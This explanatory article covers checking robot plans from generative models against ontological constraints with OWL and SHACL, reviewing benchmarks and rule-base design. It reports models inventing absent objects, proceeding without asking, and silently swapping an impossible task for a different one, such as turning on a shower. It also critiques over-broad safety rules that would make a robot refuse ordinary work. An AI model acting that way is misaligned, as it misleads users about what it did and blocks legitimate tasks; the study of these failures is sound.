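# Checking whether generative models respect hard ontological constraints in robots

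## What an ontological constraint is, and how generative models break one

In computer science, an ontology is a formal statement of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they may be related. Roboticists write ontologies so that a robot's software can work with facts that people take for granted, for instance that a cup is a container, or that nobody can lift a cup that isn't there. Many robots now also rely on generative models, which are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images, video or movements. A model's output usually agrees with these facts because the examples did, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it will.

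Suppose someone asks a household robot for a drink in a cup. The kitchen has a carton of juice in the fridge, two glasses on a shelf and a table, but no cup. The robot sends the request to a language model along with a list of the objects its camera found. The model returns a plan to go to the shelf, pick up the cup, pour the juice and bring the cup to the table. The plan sounds plausible because most kitchens have cups and most text about drinks in kitchens mentions them. But when the robot reaches for the shelf, its gripper either closes on nothing or knocks over a glass.

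### Rules, scenes and constraints

The general part of an ontology is its rule base, or TBox. For the kitchen, it would contain classes such as Cup, Glass and Container, relations such as "on" and "inside", and axioms that connect them, such as "every cup is a container" and "only a container can hold a liquid". The scene description, or ABox, contains statements about the particular objects in front of the robot, such as "glass 1 is a glass" and "glass 1 is on the shelf". The same rule base can serve every kitchen, but the robot has to build a new scene description each time it enters one.

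Real rule bases cover robots as well as furniture. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) presents OntoBOT, an ontology for service robots that also describes what each robot can do. Its developers tested it on four quite different robots by asking it the questions such an ontology should answer. Capabilities matter because "the robot can lift the pan" may be true of one robot and false of another in the same kitchen.

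An ontological constraint is a rule of the ontology that limits which descriptions are allowed. The constraint is hard if no output may break it, however useful the output would otherwise be. "Prefer a clean glass" is a preference, and a robot with only dirty glasses can trade it off against the person's thirst. "Pick up only what exists" leaves nothing to trade. Six kinds of constraint come up again and again:

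| Kind | Rule in the kitchen | Output that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The robot may pick up only objects that are in the room | A plan to pick up a cup |
| Class membership | Only a container can be filled | A plan to fill the chopping board with juice |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both metal and plastic | A scene description that lists the pan as steel and also as plastic |
| Number | The gripper holds at most one object | A plan that picks up the second glass with the first still in the gripper |
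| Allowed relation | Nothing can be inside an object smaller than itself | A scene description that puts the fridge inside a glass |
| Persistence | An object goes on existing, and stays put until something moves it | A predicted video in which a glass vanishes as the arm passes |

The missing cup differs slightly from the other errors in this list because no general rule forbids cups. The rule base alone is enough to detect a fridge inside a glass in any kitchen, but detecting the missing cup also requires the scene description of this particular kitchen. Even then, the plan fails the check only if the robot may treat an unlisted cup as absent, which a closed-world assumption allows and an open-world assumption does not.

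A model confabulates when it produces plausible content with no basis in its input or in the world. Most of the papers below call this hallucination. Confabulation overlaps with constraint violation, but either can occur without the other. If a model invents a cup and the kitchen happens to contain one, the plan breaks no constraint. If a faulty camera system adds a cup to the scene description and the model copies it into the plan, the model hasn't confabulated, but the robot still reaches for an object that doesn't exist.

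### Four outputs that may need checking

The form of the violation depends on what the model produces. A vision model may produce the scene description and label one of the glasses as a cup, and the error then carries through to every later step. A language model may produce the plan, which refers to the cup by a name that a program can look up.

Some robots act without first producing a plan. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes controllers that select ready-made skills or write short programs from learned policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A learned policy outputs a motor command, a string of numbers for the joints and gripper. If the policy sends the arm towards a cup that isn't there, the output doesn't contain the word "cup", so a checker first has to work out what the arm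 is reaching for. Predicted videos are hard to check for a similar reason. Some robots use a generative model to forecast what the camera would see after an action, and a cup can appear on the shelf between one frame and the next. The checker has to detect this from the pixels, without a list of objects.

### The question for roboticists

In *From Cogwheels to Concepts* (April 2026), Pomarlan and colleagues ask roboticists whether we can check that a generative model keeps to hard ontological constraints, if there are any. They propose using ontologies as guard rails, so that the model can make suggestions freely but the robot accepts only those within the limits set by the ontology.

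The weaknesses of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) are a reason to put a guard rail outside the model. Sridharan's *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* describes them as opaque and prone to arbitrary decisions in new situations, while robots in practical use need transparency. By contrast, people write the rules in a rule base and can read them, and a program that applies those rules to the same scene description gives the same verdict each time. When the program blocks a plan, it can report the rule and the line in the scene description that led to the verdict. However, someone has to write the rules, and they cover only what that person thought of.

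Pomarlan and colleagues also doubt that language models can plan, but their doubts rest on older models and are a poor reason to want a guard rail in late 2026. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 newly generated planning problems in eight domains, some with plans of more than a thousand steps. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string to remove hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

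But this result doesn't resolve the problem with the cup. Corrêa and colleagues wrote their problems in PDDL, a standard planning language that divides each problem much as an ontology does. A domain file holds the types, relations and actions, and a task file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The task file is complete and correct by construction, so a model never has to notice that something the goal requires is missing. The researchers also ran every plan through a validation program and discarded those that failed. Better planning has raised the share of plans that pass, but they still needed this check because a language model, unlike a conventional planner, doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid.

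### How often models invent objects: HEAL

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured the cup problem most directly, in *HEAL*. They altered an existing test of household robot planning so that the task disagreed with the scene, then ran 12 models on 2,574 altered prompts set in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

Each prompt gives the model an instruction in ordinary language and a text description of the scene. The description lists each object's current state and the states it can take. For example, a chair might be CLEAN, and its possible states might be CLEAN, FREE, GRABBED and OCCUPIED. The model has to turn the instruction into formal goals, each of which either assigns a state to an object or specifies a relation between two objects, such as the soap being inside the washing machine. Other software would then plan the movements, so an error in the goals would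 affect every later step.

Because the goals are symbols, a hallucination can be defined exactly. If O is the set of objects in the scene and S is the set of allowed states, an output contains a hallucination when it mentions any object outside O or any state outside S. Testing for this is already a small ontological check, covering whether the objects exist and whether the states are allowed.

The researchers created the disagreement in four ways:

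- They added a distractor to the instruction, an object that the scene lacks and the task doesn't need (438 prompts). In the kitchen this would be "bring me a drink from beside the toaster".
- They removed from the scene an object that the task does need (1,260 prompts).
- They renamed the objects in the scene with synonyms, so that the instruction mentions a bucket and the scene lists a pail (438 prompts).
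- They swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one, leaving none of the objects that the task requires (438 prompts).

Their main measure is the share of invented objects among all the objects that a model mentions:

invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

The figures below are percentages for VirtualHome, for eight of the models.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Distractor added | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | All needed objects missing |
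|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |

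On ordinary prompts, most of these models rarely invented objects. When every needed object was missing, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.0% to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how many of the missing objects still appeared in the output. Llama-3.3-70B included 60% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%.

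Models invented objects less often overall in BEHAVIOR, whose instructions state the goal more literally. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented none there, even when the scene contained nothing they needed. But in that same condition, Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 45.0% and Gemma-2-9B's was 73.1%, both higher than in VirtualHome.

Two of the four conditions probably overstate the danger. A model that writes "bucket" when the scene lists a pail has identified the right object under the wrong name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst score comes from this kind of error. A robot that required names to match exactly would block a sound plan. In the distractor condition, one instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into a printer that wasn't there, and the model produced the goal of not touching the printer. That counts as a hallucination, but any plan would meet the goal because there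 is no printer to touch. The other two conditions, the removed object and the swapped scene, match the kitchen without a cup. The models did badly there, and those failures are less excusable because the right output was no plan at all.

The reasoning text of the smaller models shows how this happens. When asked to start a washing machine that wasn't in the scene, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", and added it to the goals anyway. Extra reasoning also led at least one larger model to invent more objects. When every needed object was missing, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 36.0% of the objects it mentioned with its reasoning mode on, and 18.4% with it off.

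The models got states wrong less often, partly because the researchers hadn't altered them. One model gave a chair the state ARRANGED, which is not on the chair's list of states. Another gave a coffee filter the state "INSIDE coffee_maker", which treats a relation between two objects as a property of one. A person would understand both, but the software that has to carry them out can't interpret either.

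Telling the models about their errors helped, and specific feedback helped more than general feedback. In the swapped-scene condition, Llama-3-8B initially reproduced 66% of the missing objects. A reminder that its answer was inconsistent with the scene reduced this to 59%, and a message naming the invented objects reduced it to 25%, though such a message requires a checker to identify those objects. Combining images with text also helped slightly. In a small trial with distractors, three vision-language models, which accept both kinds of input, made fewer errors with an image and a text description than with either alone.

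Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone building a check is that models sometimes replace an impossible task with a different one that uses only objects in the scene. When the washing machine was missing, one model turned on the shower. Another, told to pick up and stroke a cat in a room without one, noted that the cat was missing and picked up some clothes. An existence check would pass both outputs because every object in their goals exists. In the swapped-scene condition, some outputs without invented objects declined the task or returned an empty plan, and the rest substituted another task. The share that declined or returned an empty plan was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B.

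Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge limits to HEAL. They tested objects and states but not counts, attributes or spatial relations. That leaves four of the six kinds of constraint in the kitchen without a measured rate: disjointness, number, allowed relations and persistence. No robot carried out any of the goals, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Newer models

Tests from 2026 gave mixed results, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models a photograph of a scene and gave them an instruction that a robot should decline. In 1,250 cases the instruction named an object that was not in the picture, which is almost the same as the cup problem. GPT-5.4 declined 10.4% of these, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (a model made for robots) 31.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 59.4%. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash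 did best, at 75.2%, so newer models were not always more cautious.

Inventing an object is only one way a model can fail to decline a bad instruction. Yeke and colleagues had a model sort GPT-5.4's failures across all their categories of bad instruction. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of several candidates without asking which was meant. In 430 cases it fabricated a target, such as a red card beside a box where there was no card. In another 287 it proposed to look for the missing object and then carry on, which a person might consider reasonable if the object had just been mislaid.

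GPT-5.4 Mini also did worse with more reasoning. It declined 12.7% of the requests for absent objects with reasoning turned off and 4.6% at the highest setting. This result and the Gemini 2.5 Flash result in HEAL suggest that more reasoning can't be relied on to prevent this error.

Adding a paragraph to the prompt that listed when to abstain had the largest effect. On a mixed sample of 1,000 instructions, it raised the share that Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's share from 15.4% to 88.3%. So a good part of the low scores came from not telling the models they could refuse. But the gains need some discounting, because every instruction in the benchmark should be refused and a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The labels also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which listed what was and wasn't in each photograph, and its own score may benefit from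 that.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models detect a conflict stated in their instructions far better than they detect missing information, which they often invent. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern in the robot test. It declined 29.0% of contradictory instructions, such as handing over a block without touching it, but only 10.4% of those involving an absent object. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both declined instructions involving an absent object more often than contradictory ones. The ordering seems to vary with the model and the test, and a designer can't rely on models to catch either kind of error.

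Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna inside three planning systems for 1,350 simulated household episodes, with tasks like fetching water or laying a table for guests. One system, ReAct, lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last. It tried to use a non-existent object in one of its 450 episodes (0.2%), and the other two systems never did.

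That doesn't contradict the earlier results, since a share of episodes and a share of mentioned objects are different quantities. The conditions were also easier, because the model had a running description of the house and got feedback after each action, while the models in HEAL had to commit to all their goals at once. In some episodes the researchers gave the robot an outdated memory, and they did not count an attempt to use an object from that memory as an invention. But if the kitchen robot planned to fetch a remembered cup that somebody had since taken away, it would still be planning to use something that isn't there. It would break the other half of the persistence rule, which says that objects stay put only until something moves them.

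Even in these episodes, absent objects caused a different problem. When the researchers removed a target and left no substitute, ReAct's score for efficiently completing the rest of the task fell by 14 percentage points. In some failed runs, ReAct kept returning to places it had already searched.

The systems broke other rules far more often than the existence rule. Muriki and colleagues recorded an action without its prerequisites, such as picking up an object before going over to it, in 46.0% of episodes for ReAct, 23.1% for a system that plans over several guesses about the world, and 13.8% for a system that hands the model's subgoals to a conventional planner with explicit preconditions. The last system's low rate is consistent with formal checks helping, but the researchers caution that it doesn't establish the cause. ReAct still completed the most tasks, 45.3% against about a third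 for each of the others.

Huang and colleagues found a subtler failure when they compared ten recent models. The models completed between 19.1% and 80.3% of planning tasks and between 9.3% and 47.8% of tasks that required handling objects. In one household task, the robot had to leave a clean bar of soap in the bath. One model issued a valid command to put the soap in "Bathtub" but met only one of three goal conditions, because the simulator treats the tub and its basin as separate objects and the goal required the basin. Another model made the same mistake, but it detected the unmet goal, moved the soap and finished the task. The first model's plan broke no rule that the simulator enforced, but it put the soap in the tub when the person meant the basin.

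Building a system around an ontology shifts the errors in the same direction. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner that grounds its scene description in an ontology and uses a conventional planning tool to search for a plan. Every plan it returned ran without a precondition failure, and removing the planning tool cut the success rate by 57 percentage points. The system still failed 17 of 150 tasks, mostly because it picked the wrong object or place, or dropped part of the goal when translating the instruction. On a physical robot, perception errors also cause failures. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) reports a small test in which a service robot produced correct plans for all ten tasks but completed only six. In the other four, the vision system failed to find an object or recognise a person, or the robot was no longer where its map placed it.

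## Writing the constraints so that a machine can check them

A program can check a rule such as "pick up only what exists" only if the rule is written in a formal language. The two main candidates are OWL and SHACL, both standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). They each work on a scene description written as a graph of triples, where a triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "glass_1 on shelf_1". Programs process this graph differently depending on the language, so a model's mistake can count as a violation in one and go undetected in the other.

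OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a logic for deriving consequences. A reasoner works out what follows from its axioms and the scene together. Suppose the axioms are "every steel object is a metal object" and "every metal object conducts electricity". If the camera system reports a steel pan, the reasoner infers that the pan conducts electricity, although nobody entered that fact. The reasoner also detects contradictions, which are sets of statements that cannot all be true.

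SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a language for validating graph data. A shape selects nodes in a graph, such as every gripper, and lists the conditions they must meet. A validator uses the graph's triples to test each selected node, and reports the node, relation and condition behind every violation. SHACL became a standard in 2017. According to *SHACLEval* (Reiz, Dibowski and colleagues, 2025), it arose because people who mainly wanted to model data found OWL's open-world assumption counterintuitive.

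Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche (2021) argue that SHACL is itself a description logic, one of the family of logics on which OWL rests. The two languages can express many of the same conditions, but they are used for different tasks. An OWL reasoner infers what must hold in every world compatible with the statements, while a SHACL validator tests whether one particular graph meets the conditions.

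### What a missing fact means

Under OWL's open-world assumption, an unlisted cup may still exist. In SHACL, by contrast, if a shape requires at least one location for an object and the graph contains none, the validator reports a violation.

Robotics projects sometimes mix the two assumptions. OntoBOT, the service-robot ontology in *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities*, uses OWL, but its developers answered their test questions with database queries, which treat an unlisted capability as one the robot doesn't have. One of those questions is which capabilities a robot lacks for a task. The developers did not list pouring as a capability of a robot called HSR because they knew of no report that it could pour. The queries would therefore count pouring as a missing capability, while an OWL reasoner with the same facts could not determine whether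 HSR can pour.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for the open-world assumption in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*. They built VIRF, a system that checks a language model's household plans against safety rules in OWL. They argue that if a sensor fails to report that a container holds a flammable liquid, a closed-world program will wrongly treat the contents as non-flammable. If nobody has recorded whether the stove works, such a program will reject a plan to cook on it, whereas VIRF can ask the user.

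A check that uses the open-world assumption can still miss a violation when information is missing. Suppose a rule forbids metal in a running microwave, and the scene description omits the material of a bowl inside. The reasoner can't prove that the bowl is metal, so it reports no violation, and a robot that needs only that result to act will start the microwave. Wu and colleagues address this case with an extra rule that flags any object whose material has the explicit value "unknown", but the rule works only if the vision system writes "unknown" into the scene description instead of leaving the material out.

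A SHACL shape that requires a material for everything in the microwave would catch the omission. Wu and colleagues compare OWL with several alternatives, including PDDL and the programming language Prolog, but not with SHACL. Their argument counts against programs that treat missing evidence of danger as safety, but much less against a closed-world check that requires evidence of safety. However, such a check will also reject many harmless plans when the scene description is incomplete.

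### Four errors in both languages

The table follows four errors that a model could make in the kitchen.

| Error | Rule | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pick action targets cup_1, which the robot has never located | Every target has a location | Infers that cup_1 is somewhere | Reports a violation, since cup_1 has no location |
| The gripper holds cup_1 and cup_2 | A gripper holds at most one object | Infers that cup_1 and cup_2 are the same cup, unless another statement makes them different | Reports a violation, since there are two values and the maximum is one |
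| pot_1 is both metal and plastic | Nothing is both metal and plastic | Finds a contradiction if an axiom makes the classes disjoint | Reports nothing unless a shape forbids the combination |
| The output contains an invented relation, "restingUpon", or an invented class, "SipVessel" | Every term belongs to the vocabulary | Treats them as new terms | Catches the relation if a closed shape covers the node, and usually misses the class |

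The OWL result for the missing cup looks perverse, but it follows from the axiom. If every target has a location and cup_1 is a target, then cup_1 has a location, even if nobody knows where. The SHACL version turns the same sentence into a demand on the data:

```
ex:TargetShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetObjectsOf ex:hasTarget ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:locatedAt ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

The second line selects every target of an action, and the third requires each target to have at least one location. The graph has no location for cup_1, so the validator reports it.

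OWL can also catch the missing cup if another program makes the closed-world assumption for it. VIRF has a rule that matches any manipulation of an object whose "isLocated" value is false. OWL doesn't treat a missing location as false, so the other program has to check whether the robot has found the cup and, if it hasn't, write "isLocated false" into the scene description.

Neither version works if the language model can also supply the location. A model that invents a cup may also invent its location on the shelf, and the invented triple would satisfy the shape. For this check, locations have to come from the robot's sensors or its map.

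Using the two languages together can also hide the error. The SHACL standard gives an example of a man who works for an organisation that the data doesn't classify as a company. The shape requires a company, so the validator reports a violation. But suppose the rule base also contains an OWL axiom that whatever a person works for is a company. If a reasoner runs first and adds its conclusions to the graph, the organisation is classified as a company and the validator no longer reports the violation. A rule base that combines the two languages therefore shouldn't let the reasoner infer the facts that the shapes require.

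The two cups involve a different assumption, which is that two names in OWL may refer to one thing. If the gripper can hold only one object and it holds cup_1 and cup_2, the reasoner concludes that they are the same cup. It finds a contradiction only if other statements imply that the cups are different. The perception software could declare this in the scene description for every pair of objects that it tracks separately. It would also follow if cup_1 were ceramic, cup_2 were plastic, and those classes were disjoint.

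SHACL counts names, so two names violate a maximum of one. This violation can be false. If the camera system records one cup from two angles and lists it twice, the validator will report a violation although the gripper holds a single cup. OWL would correctly infer that the two names belong to one object.

OWL needs only one axiom to make the metal and plastic classes disjoint, so classifying the pot as both creates a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner can't give useful answers about the rest of the kitchen until a person or program removes one of the conflicting statements. A SHACL shape can also require that no metal object is a plastic object, but the validator reports the pot and continues checking the other objects. In either language, the rule can't handle a steel pot with a plastic handle unless the pot's parts have separate entries.

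SHACL can also miss a conflict that depends on inference. A validator follows subclass links in the data, so it can recognize a member of SteelPot as a metal object if the data links the two classes. W3C doesn't require validators to draw the other conclusions that an OWL reasoner would. If an OWL axiom makes every pot metal and the scene description lists pot_1 as a plastic pot, a reasoner can find the clash, but a validator without inference can't. An author can declare in the shapes which kind of inference they depend on, and a validator that doesn't support it must then signal a failure. Reiz and colleagues note that results differ between validators because this declaration is optional, so it seems unwise to omit it for a hard constraint.

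### Invented terms and vocabulary lookup

Suppose a model writes "cup_1 restingUpon shelf_1" when the vocabulary contains only "on". An OWL reasoner treats "restingUpon" as a relation without axioms, so it can't contradict anything. Strict OWL requires a declaration for every term, but some tools accept undeclared terms, and a model can easily declare a term it has invented.

An invented class can do more damage, because it can stop other rules from applying. If the model labels the gripper a "Grabber", the axioms and shapes for grippers no longer apply to it, and the checker reports no violation when the gripper holds two cups.

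Closed shapes in SHACL partly solve this problem. A closed shape restricts a node to the relations it lists, plus any named exceptions. In the standard's example, the shape for people is closed, and the validator reports a person with a birth date because the shape doesn't list that relation. A closed shape for cups would also catch "restingUpon". But it checks only the nodes it selects. The relation that assigns a class to a node is normally among the exceptions, so "SipVessel" would pass.

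Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* shows that ordinary hand-written SHACL shapes can miss invented terms. The test covered three public vocabularies, using 100 clean graphs and 100 graphs with one or two invented terms for each. All 300 graphs with invented terms passed the shapes. A program that looked up each term in the vocabulary flagged all 300 and raised no false alarms on the clean graphs.

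These perfect scores largely follow from the test's design. The testers added the invented terms to otherwise valid graphs, and the shapes didn't cover those terms. They had also confirmed that each invented term was missing from the vocabulary, which is what the lookup detects. No language model wrote any of the graphs, so the test doesn't measure how often models invent terms or how often a lookup would reject a good output. It does show that a team can't rely on ordinary shapes to find invented terms.

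Invented terms pass SHACL validation because the validator checks only what a shape covers. Tesseract Academy attributes this to SHACL being open-world, which is misleading. When a shape requires a location, the validator treats a missing location as a violation, which is closed-world behaviour. A roboticist who accepted the "open-world" label might wrongly conclude that SHACL can't catch a cup without a location.

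The 2017 SHACL standard seems to allow most of a vocabulary check, although a companion article, Tesseract Academy's *SHACL validates shapes, not vocabulary*, also says that the core of SHACL can't express one. Restricting the class of every classified node to a list of allowed values would reject "SipVessel". A closed shape over the same nodes, with every legitimate relation listed as an exception, would reject "restingUpon". A node without a class could still escape both checks, and the lists would have to change with the vocabulary, though a script could generate them.

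W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft from August, would reduce this bookkeeping. It lets a closed shape collect its permitted relations from a node's classes and their parent classes. Another new condition accepts a class only if it descends from a given root, so an invented class with no recorded parent would fail. But the check looks for the parent in the data, so a model that could add "SipVessel is a kind of Container" there could make its invented class pass. The model should therefore be able to write only to the scene description, not the rule base.

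A separate vocabulary lookup is simpler. Before the reasoner or validator runs, a program collects every class and relation in the output and rejects any that the rule base doesn't declare. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* describes a stricter version for scientific databases, where terms often have numeric identifiers. The model has to give both the identifier and the official label, and the program checks that the identifier exists, belongs to the permitted part of the vocabulary and matches the label. The program would reject the identifier for "protein binding" if the model labelled it "DNA binding". LinkML says this dramatically reduces hallucination but gives no measurements. The label would add little in a kitchen vocabulary with readable names such as "Cup".

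The same method works for objects and states, as in HEAL, though an exact lookup also rejects harmless synonyms. A lookup can't detect valid terms combined in a way that makes no sense, as in "Fridge_1 inside glass_1".

### The cost of expressive power

To reject the fridge in the glass, a program has to compare the sizes of two objects, and standard OWL axioms can't do that. SHACL can collect the sizes of everything inside the glass and require each to be less than the size of the glass. But if a size is missing, the fridge passes because there is nothing to compare, so another shape is needed to require every object to have a size.

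An author who wants to stay with OWL could add SWRL, a language of if-then rules with variables. A SWRL rule can state that a description is wrong if it places an object inside a smaller one. Wu and colleagues decided against SWRL because its unrestricted combination with OWL is undecidable, meaning that no program can guarantee an answer in finite time for every input. They considered that unacceptable in a safety check. A well-known compromise restores decidability by applying SWRL rules only to named objects. It would suit a robot, since the scene description names every object it lists.

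OWL 2 DL, the version that VIRF uses, is decidable, but a check that is guaranteed to finish can still take a very long time. In the worst case, checking an ontology for contradictions is complete for nondeterministic double exponential time. Roughly, the number of steps can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the ontology, even for an idealised machine that always guesses correctly. That is 65,536 when n is 4 and more than four billion when n is 5.

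Real rule bases rarely come close to this limit. Checking one step of a plan against VIRF's kitchen rule base, which has 114 axioms, takes one to two seconds, nearly all of it in the reasoner. That is acceptable before the robot moves but too slow during a movement. Validating a graph against SHACL's core shapes is much faster in the worst case. The time grows at most polynomially as long as no shape refers back to itself.

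OWL also has three profiles that omit some features to make reasoning faster. The table lists each profile's worst-case computational complexity and the kitchen rules it can express.

| Version | Cost of checking for contradictions | Nothing is both metal and plastic | A gripper holds at most one object | Metal in a running microwave is dangerous | Every target is located somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
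| OWL 2 DL | Double exponential or worse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EL | Polynomial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RL | Polynomial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| QL | Polynomial or better | Yes | No | No | Yes |

EL suits very large collections of classes, such as medical terminologies. QL lets a program answer questions with ordinary database queries, but it can't combine several conditions with "and" to define a danger. RL can't infer that an object has a location without naming the place. This limit matters little for a robot, because that inference is what lets the missing cup pass the check. In theory, RL looks like the best fit for these rules.

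Wu and colleagues chose the full language over EL because EL lacks "or", "only" and most limits on number, but their own rules hardly use these features. The microwave rule needs just "and" and "some", which EL allows. Of the hand-written rules in their appendix, none contains "only" or a count, and two contain "or", which a rule's writer can avoid by splitting "a mug or a cup" into two rules. A simpler reasoner might have handled most of the rule base, but they don't report testing one.

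### Where the rules come from

Most rule bases build on earlier work. OntoBOT's developers agreed on a set of test questions with robotics experts, reused several existing ontologies and added only three classes and seven relations. Researchers can also extract rules from demonstrations. But most safety rules are written as ordinary prose in manuals and official guidance, and turning them into axioms by hand is slow.

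Wu and colleagues used a language model to speed this up. They collected about 40 documents on kitchen safety, from sources such as food-safety agencies, fire departments and insurers, along with a few company blogs. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. An expert asked a question, such as what the rules are for electrical appliances near water.
2. A search program retrieved the most relevant passages.
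3. Gemini 2.5 drafted an axiom and cited the sentences that supported it.
4. Software replaced the draft's terms with matching terms from the existing vocabulary. For a new concept, the model proposed a parent class, for instance placing Knife under SharpUtensil. A further check looked for contradictions with the existing rules.
5. An expert compared the axiom with the cited text and accepted, edited or rejected it. If sources conflicted, official standards outranked manufacturers' warnings, and both outranked general advice.

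Three experts reviewed 124 draft axioms in two days, averaging about three and a half minutes on each. They accepted 63 without changes, made minor edits to 21 and major edits to 8, and rejected 32, which left 92 approved axioms. Some of the edited or rejected drafts were too broad, such as one about all liquids that should have covered only flammable ones. In others, the model had inferred a hazard that the source didn't mention.

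The procedure is fast, and the citations let readers trace a rule to its source. But the experts' approval is the only measure of the rules' quality. Wu and colleagues don't report a review of the 92 rules by a second group of experts, or how often the three experts disagreed.

The drafted rules also left out much of what people consider too obvious to write down, so the researchers added common-sense rules by hand. In VIRF's main test, 11.9% of plans were hazardous when the model had no rules, 11.0% when it had only the drafted rules, and 1.0% when it had only the hand-written ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the drafted rules, because about 28% of them concern food safety and chemicals, which the test barely covers.

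### Rules that are consistent but wrong

The automatic check in the fourth step finds only contradictions, so it misses most bad safety rules. Most of VIRF's rules classify anything that matches a description as dangerous. Such a rule causes a contradiction only if the rule base also classifies the same thing as safe, and few rule bases list what is safe.

Several of the rules that Wu and colleagues print would cause trouble in an ordinary kitchen:

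- Every pot is metal. With this axiom, the reasoner will treat a glass pot as metal and the robot will refuse to heat soup in it. Even if the camera correctly reports glass, there is no contradiction unless another axiom limits the pot to one material.
- A microwave that contains a mug or cup is dangerous. The stated reason is that mugs may have metal parts, but the rule covers every ceramic mug and applies even when the microwave is off.
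- A knife that has touched both raw meat and vegetables is dangerous. The rule ignores the order of the two events and whether anyone washed the knife in between. A knife that has touched both stays dangerous for good. A correct version needs a rule about time.
- Slicing while holding a knife is an error. This one reflects a quirk of the simulator, in which the slice action fails if the robot already has the knife in its hand. On a physical robot it would forbid the normal way to cut a tomato.

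People wrote the mug and slicing rules, so the problem isn't confined to rules drafted by a language model. A rule can also be right only in some places. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their sources carry cultural assumptions, and that a rule for a North American kitchen may not hold elsewhere.

Missing rules are harder to notice because nothing in the rule base points to them. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave, which the reasoner will not flag without a relevant axiom. They propose writing rules about broad classes, so that a ban on living things in microwaves covers cats, hamsters and anything else the vocabulary classifies as living. People then have to think of fewer rules, but the robot is still unprotected against hazards that nobody has classified.

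A practical safeguard is to test each rule on two similar scenes, one it should reject and one it should accept. A steel bowl and a ceramic mug in the microwave would have revealed the flaw in the mug rule, and a washed knife would have revealed the flaw in the knife rule.

### Choosing a foundational ontology

Many rule bases place classes such as Cup and Microwave under a foundational ontology, a small set of very general categories such as object, event and quality. The best-known foundational ontologies include BFO (Basic Formal Ontology), which VIRF uses, and DOLCE (Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering), which OntoBOT builds on.

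The choice of upper ontology can change what counts as a violation because its general categories come with disjointness axioms. In the full version of DOLCE, nothing can be both an object and the matter that constitutes it. If a model classifies pot_1 as both a pot and an amount of steel, the result is a contradiction, and the correct description is that an amount of steel constitutes the pot. BFO has no separate category for amounts of matter, so the same classification needn't cause a contradiction.

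Outside robotics, *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) links BFO to a W3C vocabulary for recording where data came from. A reasoner checked the 312 individuals in the examples from W3C's documentation and found two that were inconsistent with the mapping. One was a protein sample, which BFO treats as a thing that persists through time. Because the example attached a relation to the wrong item, the reasoner inferred that the sample was also something that happens, and BFO doesn't allow anything to be both. This looks like a mistake in the example that BFO helped to expose.

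The other was a sorting activity with a single time stamp. The mapping treats an activity as a process and a single moment as the boundary of a process, and nothing can be both. A robot's log that recorded "pouring_1 at 10:32" would violate the same constraint under this mapping, even if the robot had poured correctly.

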